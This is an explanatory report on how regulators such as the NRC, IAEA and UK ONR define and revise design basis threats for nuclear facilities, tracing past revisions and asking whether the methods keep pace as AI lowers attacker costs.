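# Revising design basis threats for critical facilities as AI lowers attacker costs

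## What is a design basis threat?

A design basis threat (DBT) is the set of attacker attributes that a regulator requires a facility to design and test its protection against. It covers how many attackers there are, how they are armed and trained, what vehicles and explosives they bring, and whether someone who works at the site is helping them. Regulators call each of these attributes an adversary characteristic. Governments write DBTs mainly for nuclear facilities, such as power reactors, plants that handle weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, and nuclear weapons sites.

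The term comes from engineering. The designer of a dam or reactor chooses a flood or earthquake of a certain size, called the design basis, and must show that the structure would survive it. A design basis threat (DBT) is the equivalent for deliberate attack, and it gives guards, engineers and inspectors one agreed opponent to plan against. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil nuclear facilities, has had DBTs in its rules since 1979, according to its question-and-answer page on them. The company that runs the plant, called the operator here and the licensee in US rules, must be able to defeat the attackers in the DBT, normally with a private guard force. The operator does not have to be able to defeat a stronger attack, which is called "beyond-DBT".

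A DBT sets out the threat a facility must be ready for, even if nobody expects an attack. It is not a prediction and gives no date or probability. For *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed NRC and intelligence officials, who knew of no specific plan to attack a US nuclear plant. The plants still had to be ready for a trained and armed team.

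A design basis threat falls short of the worst attack anyone can think of. In the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that brought in the present US rule, the commissioners rejected a "worst case" standard, reasoning that there is no limit to the attacks people can conceive. Their staff work from tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. The commissioners then choose the largest adversary they judge a private guard force can reasonably take on.

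The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issues recommendations that guide national regulators. Its 2021 guide for governments, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, asks for a combination of capabilities that could realistically occur in one adversary. A regulator that combined the largest group on record, the heaviest weapons ever found on a different group, and the best-placed insider from a third case would be describing an opponent that has never existed. The guide is more demanding than the NRC's wording in telling governments to consider credible capabilities even if no attacker has shown them yet, because protection built only for known threats may fail against later ones.

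### The rule, the restricted documents and the security plan

The American DBT is spread over several documents. The public can read only the most general one, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which is about a page long and usually cited as 10 CFR 73.1. It contains two DBTs. One covers radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against a nuclear facility that could endanger the public through radiation. The other covers theft or diversion of enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium to matter for a weapon.

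Power reactors have to protect only against sabotage. Their spent fuel is so bulky, hot and radioactive that the NRC does not consider it attractive to steal. The few fuel plants that handle weapons-usable material in bulk have to protect against both sabotage and theft. The two DBTs have the same legal requirements, but their supporting restricted documents differ, and the NRC classifies the differences.

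Those restricted documents are called adversary characteristics documents. They contain the details that an attacker would most like to know and a sceptical outsider would most like to check, such as the specific weapons and ammunition that guards must be ready for. The NRC also withholds the number of attackers and the size of the vehicle bomb. Some of the material is classified, and the rest is "safeguards information", a US category for security details that are unclassified but withheld from the public.

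The NRC treats the restricted documents as guidance, so it can revise them after one of its regular threat reviews without amending the public rule, provided the new content still fits the rule's wording. The commissioners deliberately left that wording loose. In 2007 they widened what the restricted documents could cover by changing "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons to "including" and dropping the words "several persons" from the description of the attacking force.

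Some members of the public called the arrangement secret rulemaking. Industry groups wanted the restricted documents incorporated into the rule by reference, so that operators would have a proper say when the details changed. The commissioners rejected both objections. They answered that everything legally binding is in the public text, and that anyone can argue about how many attackers a plant should prepare for without knowing the present figure. The second answer is rather weak, because people who don't know the figure cannot tell whether they are proposing a higher or lower one. The arrangement also means that § 73.1 can stay the same for years whether or not the NRC updates the assumed attacker in the restricted documents, so an outsider reading the rule today cannot tell what the NRC has done about drones or AI tools.

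The DBT describes the attacker. The operator then chooses the walls, sensors and guard posts and sets them out in a security plan, which the NRC reviews and approves. Every comparable plant gets the same DBT. One commenter on the draft of the 2007 rule objected that plants differ in their location and in how many people live nearby, but the NRC held that the security plan should account for such differences. Under the IAEA guide, governments instead tailor the attacker's attributes to particular facilities, based on location, design and local threats.

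US rules also set fixed requirements that apply whatever the DBT contains, such as a minimum of ten armed responders. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements*, a rule proposed in June 2026, would remove that minimum and many other fixed requirements, but the NRC would still measure a plant's protection against the DBT in § 73.1. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes*, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, complained that the old security regulations reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". If the proposal is adopted, the DBT will matter more, because operators with fewer fixed requirements will have little else to base the size of their defences on.

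### What the public rule lists

Put into plain words, the attributes in the Code of Federal Regulations are these:

- The attackers can come as one group through one entry point, as several groups through several, as separate individuals, or as a mixture. The operator must be ready for every one of these.
- They are well trained, with military skills, and willing to kill or to die.
- They know enough about the plant to find the equipment that matters.
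- They may have inside help. It can be passive, such as passing on information, or active, such as disabling alarms or joining the fight. The rule also lists an internal threat as a separate item.
- They carry automatic weapons with silencers and long range, explosives, and agents that incapacitate people.
- They may use land or water vehicles to bring themselves and their equipment close to the plant's vital areas.
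- They may use a land vehicle or a boat as a bomb, and may time it to go with an assault.
- They may mount a cyber attack.

The list gives no quantities, and its entire cyber entry is "A cyber attack." In the 2007 notice, the NRC adds a little detail, explaining it as the ability to exploit weaknesses in a site's computers and communications to alter or destroy data and code, lock people out, or stop the computers and the equipment they control.

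The rule does not mention aircraft or drones. The commissioners considered attack from the air in 2007 and left active defence against it to the federal government. The IAEA guide includes a model DBT, a form for governments to fill in, which lists "air" as a possible route alongside road, rail, water and underground. The form also has a line for the attackers' funding, "low" or "high". Section 73.1 has no such line, although money has always helped determine which of the other attributes a group can have.

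### Detection, delay and response

A site defeats the attackers in its DBT by detecting them, delaying them and responding with enough armed people to confront them before they finish. Detection includes assessment, in which somebody checks a camera picture to decide whether an alarm was set off by an intruder or by something harmless, such as a fox. Fences, walls, doors and distance provide delay. The response comes from the guard force and any help that arrives from outside.

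To finish an act of sabotage, attackers have to destroy a target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would let the sabotage succeed. Wrecking a single pump will usually achieve nothing, because a reactor has more than one way of keeping its fuel cool. The guards can lose much of the plant and still win, as long as the attackers don't destroy everything in any one target set.

The 2026 proposal adds the idea of an "achievable" target set. The NRC defines a target set as achievable if the attackers in the DBT can destroy or disable it, the operator cannot correct the situation before a release, and the loss leads irreversibly to radiation doses above set reference values. The number of achievable target sets at a site would therefore depend on the DBT. If the attackers in the DBT were given a new capability, some target sets that they previously could not destroy or disable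 would become achievable.

The textbook measure of how well all this works is a product of two probabilities. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter from an international training course, gives it as

P(E) = P(I) × P(N)

where P(E) is the effectiveness of the system, P(I) is the probability that the response force interrupts the attackers, and P(N) is the probability that it then neutralises them, by killing or capturing them or driving them off. The course has students calculate both against the DBT that their regulator requires.

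The *EASI Model*, an appendix to a textbook on the design of physical protection, defines interruption as notifying the response force while it still has enough time to act. P(I) is therefore the chance that a sensor detects the attackers, times the chance that the message gets through, times the chance that the guards then arrive in time. In a training module from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the US government's nuclear laboratories, the attackers need 130 seconds to finish and the guards need 50 seconds to respond, so an alarm is too late if it sounds when the attackers have less than 50 seconds of work left.

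In an invented example, attackers must cross a fence and open ground, get through an outer wall and an inner door, and then do their damage. A sensor raises the alarm as they clear the fence. The guards need 7 minutes from the alarm to check the camera and get into position. One team of attackers works at the pace the site's designers assumed. Another team, which has better tools and has rehearsed, gets through the wall and the door in half the time.

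| | Expected team | Faster team |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the fence (alarm sounds) | 1 min | 1 min |
| Cross open ground | 1 min | 1 min |
| Get through the outer wall | 4 min | 2 min |
| Get through the inner door | 3 min | 1.5 min |
| Do the damage | 1 min | 1 min |
| Delay remaining after the alarm | 9 min | 5.5 min |
| Guards' response time | 7 min | 7 min |
| Margin | 2 min to spare | 1.5 min too late |

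The guards arrive 2 minutes before the expected team would do the damage, but a minute and a half after the faster team has done it. The fence, wall, door and guards are the same in both columns.

Real times vary from one attempt to the next, so the change is less abrupt than it looks in the table. Suppose that the sensor and the link to the guardroom together work 90% of the time, that guards who arrive in time win 80% of their fights, and that the margin is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. Against the expected team, the guards are in time about 84% of the time, so P(I) is 0.9 × 0.84, or about 0.76, and P(E) is about 0.61. Against the faster team, which saves three and a half minutes, they are in time about 23% of the time, and P(E) falls by roughly three quarters, to about 0.16.

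Only delay after the alarm gives the guards time to respond. If the sensor had been inside the outer wall, the expected team would have had 4 minutes of work left when the alarm sounded, and it too would have finished before the guards arrived. Attackers choose their way in, so the analyst has to repeat the calculation for every path and judge the site by the worst one.

The DBT affects the calculation through the times and probabilities. How long a door delays attackers depends on their tools and how much they have practiced, and the DBT determines what the analyst must assume about both. If the DBT is out of date, the result can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

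Gordon and Wyss (2005), of Sandia National Laboratories, regarded P(E) as well understood in physical security, and compared two methods for extending the analysis to attacks that are both physical and cyber. Combined attacks are harder to analyse because an intruder in the alarm system can lower the chance that an attack is detected, or that the alarm reaches the guards, without touching a barrier. The IAEA guide considers a cyber attack alone very unlikely to be enough to remove nuclear material, but it asks operators to plan for one that weakens detection, delay or response in support of a physical attack.

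### Who uses DBTs

The NRC's DBTs cover civil plants. The US Department of Energy (DOE) sets a separate DBT for its nuclear weapons sites and laboratories. GAO found the NRC's requirements for radiological sabotage generally less rigorous than DOE's, so two agencies of the same government can plan for different attackers. The United Kingdom also has a DBT for its civil nuclear industry but does not publish the details.

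Many other states follow the IAEA's non-binding guidance. According to the IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* page, the process usually starts with a national threat assessment drawn from intelligence, past incidents and open sources. The authorities turn this assessment into a DBT and give it to operators, who work out attack scenarios for their own sites and design against them. The IAEA asks states to consider a DBT for the most serious risks, which are theft of the most sensitive nuclear material and sabotage that could cause a large radioactive release. For lesser risks, a government can write a looser "representative threat statement", keep it to itself, and give operators a list of measures to install. Most non-nuclear power stations, waterworks and chemical plants have no DBT.

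A DBT based on what attackers have already used, discussed or trained for is a reasonable guide while new capabilities stay expensive, because few groups can then do much that earlier groups could not. When a capability becomes cheap, many groups can acquire it before any of them has used it. The task times and team sizes that a site was designed around can then be out of date before any recorded attack shows it.

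## How do regulators decide which attacker capabilities to include?

The NRC gets all its intelligence from other agencies. Its threat assessment staff read those agencies' reports and secure databases and work out what the material means for a nuclear plant. Most terrorist attacks have happened outside the United States, and GAO found in its 2006 audit that intelligence about nuclear plants was very limited. The staff therefore have to judge whether something a group did in another country, to another kind of target, could happen at an American reactor.

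In 1999, NRC staff began developing criteria for these judgements to make their recommendations more consistent and predictable. They used the resulting adversary characteristics screening process for the April 2003 DBT, which the NRC issued in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### The NRC's screening process

The staff start by reviewing intelligence for any mention of nuclear plants and for capabilities that terrorists have acquired and could use against one. In a first screen, they drop any capability that the DBT already covers, or that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group, since NRC rules do not require operators to defend against an enemy state. A capability that fails this screen can pass it a few years later, once groups other than armies have acquired it.

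The staff then weigh further factors, of which GAO gives four examples:

- **The type of group.** The staff ask whether a transnational group, or one active in the United States, has shown the capability, or only groups that operate solely abroad.
- **The country.** They ask whether the capability has appeared in North America or another stable region, or only in places with an insurgency or civil war. The NRC reasons that plotters in the United States would find it harder to keep their plans secret and their people supplied.
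- **Frequency and availability.** They ask how often groups have used the capability, and whether an attacker could buy it on the open or black market.
- **The target.** They ask whether a group has used it against a place guarded about as well as a nuclear plant or against something softer, such as the Moscow theatre that Chechen rebels seized in October 2002. They also look at the tactics and the motive.

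These factors can conflict. Suppose a weapon is cheap on the black market and insurgents have used it hundreds of times, but always in countries at war and never against a guarded site. Its frequency of use and availability count in favour of including it, while the country and the target count against. GAO mentions no weights or scores for settling such a case, and refers to "the high degree of judgment involved in assessing threat information". Of the four factors, only availability reflects price. If a capability becomes cheap, the staff will notice that more people can get it, but they will still consider who has used it, where, and against what.

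When the staff applied these factors in 2003, they favoured including commercially available equipment and opposed including weapons that terrorists had seldom used. They advised against including attackers who enter a plant by air because their review of past attacks found no significant use of that tactic against a fixed site. For the weight of equipment each attacker could carry, they relied on the experience of colleagues and contractors with security backgrounds, who had to balance a heavier load against slower movement.

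If the analysis leaves questions open, the staff can ask the intelligence agencies for more information. The staff also exchange information with DOE, whose sites face some of the same threats. The staff then decide whether to recommend including the capability, and their NRC office reviews and endorses the recommendation.

Operators and state governments comment as well. The NRC normally analyses the threat before asking the industry what the defences would cost. In 2003 it did both at once to save time, and the staff dropped some proposals after the industry objected. The NRC told GAO that it had since returned to the normal order. GAO did not think this was enough, because threat assessment is continuous and the same staff would still be dealing with the industry while they assessed the next threat. It recommended giving the industry's comments to a different office.

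The commissioners make the final decision by majority vote and can explain their votes in writing. *Commissioner McGaffigan's Comments on SECY-06-0219*, for example, approves the final 2007 rule and praises the staff's analysis of the changing threat. The commissioners also consider how much a private guard force can reasonably take on, so they may leave a capability out of the DBT even if it passes every stage of the threat analysis.

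### How the NRC set the number of attackers

The number of attackers is secret, but the NRC's 2007 notice describes how the agency chose it. NRC staff and other federal agencies examined the size of the group in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, and compared the results with earlier studies to see whether the long-term trend had changed. They kept the few very large attacks in the data rather than discarding them as outliers. They also considered terrorist manuals on armed assault and the few known attacks on protected facilities. According to GAO, the chosen number is within the size range of most known terrorist cells worldwide.

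Keeping the outliers may have made little difference. A hypothetical regulator has data on 300 attacks, 285 of them by groups of eight or fewer. Planning for eight attackers covers 95% of these cases, and it still covers 94% if the regulator adds three attacks by groups of 40. Those large attacks would matter a great deal if the regulator planned for the biggest group on record rather than for the range of most groups.

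The statistics also depend on what counts as one attack. Several members of the public argued that plants should be ready for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The NRC disagreed, noting that the US government's terrorism report for 2001 described four separate but coordinated hijackings. The NRC acknowledged that the FBI had counted the day as a single act by four coordinated teams. The government report's count adds four groups of four or five people to the data, while the FBI's adds one group of 19. The NRC's staff concluded that several such cells would not necessarily all attack a single plant, which favours the smaller group size.

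A harder problem is that many terrorist targets have little or no protection, so a group doesn't need many people to attack them. A group planning to storm a plant with a trained guard force would presumably bring more. The NRC separately examined attacks on protected sites to address this, but a handful of cases can't settle the question. DOE officials, who used similar intelligence to set their own number of attackers, told GAO that it was hard to find anything comparable to a ground assault on a nuclear site.

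The NRC's staff considered a larger number of attackers for the 2003 DBT. They rejected it because a larger cell would run a greater risk of detection before it could act in the United States. GAO reports no calculation behind this judgement, but a simple model shows the reasoning. Suppose that each member of a group has the same chance, p, of giving the plot away while the group prepares, and that these chances are independent. A group of n people then stays hidden with probability

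P(undetected) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, a group of five stays hidden 77% of the time, a group of ten 60% of the time, and a group of twenty 36% of the time. The risk of discovery could grow faster with group size than these figures suggest, because members have to communicate, and a group of twenty has 190 possible pairs while a group of five has ten. It could also grow more slowly if the leaders tell most members nothing until late in the preparations.

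The argument is a good reason to expect few very large groups, but a regulator can't use it to decide where to set the limit. In 2001, nineteen hijackers managed to board their aircraft. The intelligence and law enforcement officials GAO interviewed had no information contradicting the NRC's number, but they said the size of a future attack was uncertain.

### Used, discussed or trained for

Since nobody could list every conceivable attack, the NRC's staff work from tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. Federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies then comment on these tactics and the wording of the DBT.

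Under this rule of evidence, a tactic can qualify before anyone has carried it out. A manual or a recording of a training session may be enough. In 2003 the staff recommended including one weapon after noting that it was easy to get and appeared in captured terrorist training videos, but the commissioners removed it.

The screening factors are narrower than the rule of evidence. They concern how often groups have shown a capability, in which countries and against which targets. A tactic that a group has only talked about meets the rule of evidence but does badly in the screen, because the staff have no record of use to assess. The rule gives the staff no reason to consider a capability that no potential attacker has yet discussed, however cheap it has become.

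Regulators can also add a capability during rulemaking. Cyber attack was not in the NRC's proposed rule, but the agency added it to the final one, partly because of public comments and partly because Congress had told it to consider cyber threats.

The rule spares operators from paying to defend against purely hypothetical threats, and it gives the commissioners a standard for checking the staff's proposals. The drawback is delay, because the NRC can act on a new capability only after potential attackers have shown an interest in it and an intelligence agency has noticed.

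The delay also depends on how often the staff report. In 2006 they normally sent the commissioners a threat review every six months. According to the web page *Threat Assessment*, the NRC now does this every 12 months, in an Annual Threat Environment Review, and the staff would tell the commissioners immediately if new information cast doubt on the DBT. A review does not require any changes, and changes can be slow even when the NRC is already working on them. In January 2017 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, urged the NRC to move faster in replacing two security documents that the group considered outdated, according to All Things Nuclear's *UCS to the NRC* (2017).

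### The IAEA's procedure

The IAEA guide recommends that governments assess the threat and write the DBT as separate steps. In the national threat assessment, agencies judge how far to trust each item of information and describe each potential adversary under at least 20 headings, which include motives, numbers, weapons, computer skills, funding and local sympathisers. The government then turns the assessment into a DBT in five tasks:

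1. Officials remove adversaries who could not cause unacceptable radiological consequences, or who have neither the motive nor the intention to do so.
2. They sort the remaining adversaries into types, such as terrorists or criminals, and give each type a realistic combination of attributes.
3. They adjust those attributes for reasons of policy.
4. They tailor them to particular facilities or activities.
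5. They take comments from other authorities and affected parties, and settle the final version.

For the first task, the guide advises officials not to remove an adversary on the grounds that a site's present defences are good enough, since an operator might later take those defences away if the DBT gave no reason to keep them. Officials should also hesitate to remove a highly capable group just because it seems to lack a motive, and should record their reasons so that they can reconsider if new information arrives.

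When setting policy, officials can assume a stronger attacker than the intelligence supports, to allow for gaps in what they know or for the threat growing. They can assume a weaker one if the cost of protection outweighs the benefit. In the United States, the commissioners make these adjustments when they vote.

The guide also counts credible capabilities that no attacker has demonstrated, so a tactic can enter the assessment before any group is known to have discussed it. The NRC's rule of evidence does not allow for this. The guide leaves it to each government's experts to decide which capabilities are credible.

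For a representative threat statement, officials follow much the same steps with less rigour and leave out the tailoring. The guide suggests considering a full DBT even for a lower-risk facility when a group is known to want to attack, when a highly capable group's intentions are unknown, or when the intelligence is too limited to rely on.

The authority that the government has put in charge of the process makes the final decision. The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, or sooner after a serious event, a change in the law or a change at the facilities. Operators can also propose a review.

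The guide supplements broader IAEA recommendations from 2011, which the agency is now revising. In *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, objects that the 2011 text does not stress continuous monitoring of threats. NTI wants the IAEA's guides to set a minimum threat for every nuclear power plant, and to include in it "plausible but not yet demonstrated capabilities and tactics". For the recommendations themselves, NTI proposes more cautious wording that covers only capabilities that adversaries have demonstrated in the country or nearby.

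### The United Kingdom's procedure

In the United Kingdom, the government owns the DBT, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) checks how operators use it. *The Threat* (2022), ONR's guide for its inspectors, explains the arrangement. Several departments and agencies assess the threat, and the government condenses their assessments into a single secret document. The business department issued that document when ONR wrote the guide. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero now handles civil nuclear power, and ONR prepared *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026) on its behalf.

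According to ONR, the government owns the DBT because it marks the level of attack above which the state takes the main responsibility for defeating the attackers, and only the government can make that commitment. Government ownership also means that the body that inspects the plants doesn't set the DBT, whereas the NRC does both.

The UK government reviews the DBT every year and routinely revises it every three years. Neither the NRC nor the IAEA guide sets a fixed date for revision. Some threats change faster than that, so ONR expects operators to gather their own threat intelligence and respond to dangers that the DBT does not yet include. On cyber attacks, ONR warns that an approach based on historic information about attackers "will necessarily fail" against a hostile state using new techniques. ONR accepts that smaller operators will not be able to do as much.

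### What the method assumes

The NRC's method relies on attackers' past use of a capability to predict future use. The staff give weight to capabilities that groups have used often, in countries like the United States and against well-guarded targets. This is sensible as long as attackers mostly copy what has worked before and use the weapons they can get. It works less well for attacks with few precedents, such as September 11. It also works less well for nuclear plants than for most other targets, because few groups have attacked anything similar.

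The method also assumes that attackers need more people to do more. The NRC estimates the strength of an attack largely by counting attackers and deciding what each can carry and do. A group that wants to scout a site, break in on two sides and hold off the guards needs enough trained members for all three tasks, so a small group can attempt less than a large one.

Finally, the method assumes that people plotting an attack can be detected. The NRC's staff relied on this assumption when they rejected a larger attacking force, and the NRC relies on it when it discounts weapons that groups have used only in civil wars, where plotters have less to fear from the police.

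A regulator can fairly safely leave the largest groups out of the DBT if strong attacks need many people and large groups tend to get caught, because the police will then usually stop the most dangerous plots before they reach a plant. A group that became stronger without recruiting anyone would avoid the extra risk of detection that recruiting brings. It would also look the same as earlier groups of the same size in the NRC's statistics, which record how many people took part in an attack.

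## What made regulators revise the threat before, and how long did it take?

GAO reported in 2006 that the NRC had revised its DBT for power reactors twice since issuing it in the late 1970s. The first revision followed two incidents in February 1993, and the second followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. A 2007 revision mostly wrote the second revision into the public rule. DOE changed its own DBT more often after 2001, and GAO's audits describe the department's internal arguments in unusual detail.

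### The first DBT

Before 1976 the NRC required security measures at nuclear sites without defining the attackers those measures had to stop. In January 1976 it began a special review of 15 sites with significant amounts of weapons-usable material, which required it to define some threats. The reviewers judged eight sites adequate. In February 1977, according to the NRC, a rule change established on-site security against sabotage at power reactors. That July the agency proposed stronger protection for the plants and shipments with the most weapons-usable material. It revised the proposal after a round of comments and published it for a second round in August 1978. The NRC added the DBTs to its rules in 1979.

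Uhrig (1979), in *Domestic Safeguards in the Nuclear Industry*, traced the new requirements to the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which created the NRC. No attack on an American reactor had prompted them. Uhrig worked for the utility Florida Power & Light and disliked much of what followed the Act. To deal with the insider in the new threat, the NRC had required guard training, weapons heavier than handguns, and staff working in pairs. Uhrig thought the agency lacked a proper legal basis for expecting private guards to use deadly force and had given them vague instructions about pursuing and holding intruders.

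The NRC had no attacks on reactors to study, so it based the first DBT on attacks against other targets. It also considered requiring operators to install barriers to keep vehicles away from vital equipment, but the commissioners left this out. The NRC spent much of the next fifteen years reconsidering the requirement.

### Vehicle bombs and the 1994 rule

The NRC's *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (1994), the notice that finally changed the rule, describes those reconsiderations. In 1986, the NRC decided that guards would respond quickly enough to limit what intruders could do after driving in. In June 1988, after consulting the National Security Council about vehicle bombings in the Middle East, it again left the DBT unchanged, but told operators to write contingency plans for a vehicle bomb. In June 1991, it denied a petition to add vehicle bombs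 to the DBT. It reasoned that there had been only one truck bombing in the United States, in 1970, and none elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere, and that nobody had used a vehicle bomb outside areas of civil unrest or against a nuclear site. The staff later included these considerations (frequency, country and target) in their screening factors.

On 7 February 1993 an intruder drove through the perimeter of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. On 26 February (the NRC's notice says the 25th) a van bomb exploded at the World Trade Center in New York. The bombing was unrelated to nuclear power, and NRC staff still found no sign of an actual vehicle threat to the industry, but the attack removed most of the grounds for the 1991 decision. The NRC stressed that the plotters had organised it inside the United States, with materials from the open market there, and concluded that a similar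 plot could develop without warning.

In June 1993 the commissioners ordered an expedited rule. The NRC proposed it in November and published the final version on 1 August 1994, effective 31 August. The proposal gave operators 360 days to install barriers. They objected that equipment was hard to obtain and that bad weather and planned shutdowns would interfere, and the NRC extended the period to 18 months, which ended in February 1996.

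Operators also disputed the need for the rule. Some commenters argued that two isolated events did not justify it and that, according to the FBI, the threat from vehicles had not risen. An industry group, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, argued that a vehicle bomb counted as an attack by an enemy of the United States, which operators do not have to defend against. The NRC answered that the vehicle, explosives and know-how were readily available in the United States, so a bomber would not need a foreign state's help.

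The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the commissioners, wanted a quantitative risk assessment, although four of its members supported the rule without one. The difficulty is that the risk is a product of two probabilities:

P(damage from attack) = P(attack) × P(damage, given an attack)

The NRC refused to estimate the likelihood of an attack because it had no data on attacks against reactors and any figure would have been arbitrary. It did estimate the consequences for an existing plant, assuming that a bomb went off where it would do the most harm, and found that the contribution to reactor damage could be high. This was reasonable, but it meant the case for the rule rested on a judgement about likelihood that nobody could check. The evidence about damage would have been just as relevant in 1991.

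Other commenters asked the NRC to go further and plan for more than one insider, a larger attacking force, several teams, and attackers in boats. The NRC's 1994 file on the vehicle rule also lists a January 1991 paper about possible weaknesses against attack by watercraft. The NRC replied to the commenters that it was considering such matters in a second phase of its review, and its staff sent the commissioners classified recommendations in March 1994. The NRC did not revise the DBT again until 2003.

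In April 1995, before many operators had finished the barriers required by the 1994 rule, a much larger vehicle bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City. A critique republished as Probe International's *The NRC* (2002) complained that the rule apparently covered bombs about the size of the World Trade Center one but not the larger ones attackers had used since, and accused the NRC of "fighting the last war". The critics were partly guessing, because the maximum bomb size in the rule was secret. They were right that the NRC had not changed it, and it was not raised until eight years after the Oklahoma City bombing.

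### The orders of April 2003

The NRC's first response to September 11 left the DBT unchanged. In February 2002 it ordered interim measures, including plans for an aircraft impact and a review of cyber vulnerabilities. Its staff finished assessing vehicle bombs in October 2002 and other attacker capabilities in November. In January 2003 they sent a draft DBT to operators, federal and state authorities, and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry. The commissioners issued the new DBT by order on 29 April 2003. Operators had a year to submit new security plans and until 29 October 2004 to implement them. The NRC finished approving the plans that day.

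GAO compared the staff's final recommendations with the commissioners' decisions:

| Adversary characteristic | Staff recommendation, April 2003 | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | An increase, to within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | An increase, but to a smaller size than in the January draft | Accepted |
| Weapons | A longer list than before, without several weapons from the January draft | Accepted most of the list and removed two weapons |
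| Inside help | Active or passive | Accepted, but let operators count a staff reliability programme as reducing the chance of an active insider |
| Weight each attacker carries | A maximum that balanced load against speed | Lowered the maximum |

Every change GAO describes between the January draft and the April order weakened the assumed attacker. The staff made some of these changes after hearing from the industry, and the commissioners made the rest.

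NEI had objected to the vehicle bomb in the draft because it thought an attack with one so large was unlikely, the authorities would probably detect it, and some sites did not have enough land to keep such a bomb at a safe distance. It proposed a smaller bomb, and the staff then recommended that size, explaining that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft. NEI also opposed several weapons, which it considered too expensive to defend against or typical of an enemy state. The staff dropped a number of them, again because terrorists had rarely used them.

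GAO concluded that the process had created the appearance of industry influence on the threat assessment. The head of the threat assessment staff replied that the NRC had made no change solely because of the industry's views, and other officials pointed to further analysis and several levels of internal review. The vehicle bomb is the hardest case for the NRC to explain, because the staff arrived at the industry's figure and, as GAO noted, the intelligence had not changed in the meantime. However, against the industry's wishes, the staff kept an insider who joins the violence, whom NEI said it could find no cost-effective way to stop, and a weapon that the staff's analysis described as a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s.

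The commissioners then removed that weapon and one other. The staff had fairly strong evidence for both. One had turned up in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other was the weapon from the captured training videos. The commissioners gave no reason for the removal in the document recording their decision. In the written votes, one commissioner described the weapons as typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed, based on the threat data, that their use had become more likely, but first wanted to know whether a private guard force could reasonably defend against them. A third wanted to keep both, and told GAO that the defence against one of them was affordable.

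GAO accepted that the commissioners were entitled to decide what a private force could reasonably be expected to face, but objected that they had no agreed test for doing so. It recommended written criteria setting out the factors and their weights. The NRC answered that detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners' discretion and that the votes explained the decisions well enough. GAO had read the votes and found that the commissioners applied different standards to the same weapons. Without an agreed test, an outsider cannot predict how the NRC would treat a new capability, even if NRC staff have good evidence for it.

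The commissioners also said they expected a period of "regulatory stability", without major changes to the security rules, so that sites could adjust. By 1 November 2005, more than four years after the attacks, the NRC had tested the upgrades against the new DBT in force-on-force exercises at 20 of the 65 sites.

### The 2005 Act and the 2007 rule

The 2003 orders applied only to existing operators, and the public rule still described the older threat. In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, an advocacy group, petitioned the NRC to base the rule on the capabilities of the September 11 attackers, plus a margin of safety. The group argued in *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret* that critics had been pointing out weaknesses in the requirements for decades.

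Congress intervened with the Energy Policy Act, which became law on 8 August 2005. It directed the NRC to revise the DBT by rulemaking and to consider 12 factors, which in shortened form are:

1. the events of September 11, 2001
2. physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats
3. attack by several coordinated teams with a large number of people
4. help from several employees
5. suicide attacks
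6. attacks by water and by air
7. large explosive devices and other modern weapons
8. attackers with a sophisticated knowledge of how the facility runs
9. fires, especially long ones
10. attacks by coordinated teams on shipments of spent fuel
11. the adequacy of plans to protect the public after an attack
12. theft or diversion of nuclear material

The Act also required a force-on-force exercise at each plant at least every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

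The NRC took "consider" literally and held that Congress had not told it to adopt any of the factors. It published a proposed rule on 7 November 2005, three months after the Act, which suggests it had already done much of the drafting. About 900 people and organisations commented, mostly about the threat from aircraft, which the NRC left to the federal government. The final rule appeared on 19 March 2007 and took effect on 18 April. It included several of the factors, among them multiple teams, more than one insider, boats and cyber attack. The NRC left out fires because it considered a fire a result of an attack rather than an attribute of the attacker.

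Two of the changes reversed positions the NRC had taken in 1994. That year, a commenter asked the NRC to cover all land vehicles instead of specifying four-wheel drive, and the NRC replied that the wording needed no clarification. It deleted "four-wheel drive" in 2007. The NRC also agreed with the industry in 1994 that operators need not prepare for a vehicle intrusion and a vehicle bomb at the same time. Under the 2007 rule, the threat includes a vehicle bomb that may be coordinated with an assault.

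The Act had less effect on the plants than its list suggests. GAO found that the 2003 DBT already included some of the factors, such as suicide attacks, explosives and an assault by water. The NRC said that existing operators would not have to change their approved security plans. The rulemaking added a public text, a chance to comment on it, and requirements that would also apply to future plants. In May 2007, Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace asked a federal appeals court to review the rule (*Petition for Review*, 2007), which is still in force. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, later judged that protection against ground assault had improved since 2001 but that it was unclear whether the DBT was demanding enough.

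### DOE's revisions

DOE, which guards nuclear weapons and the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used to make them, set a higher design basis threat than the NRC did for reactors. DOE officials told GAO that the theft or detonation of a weapon would have consequences "orders of magnitude" greater than sabotage at a reactor. NRC officials added that thieves need greater capabilities than saboteurs, because thieves have to fight their way out as well as in, while saboteurs willing to die only have to reach the target.

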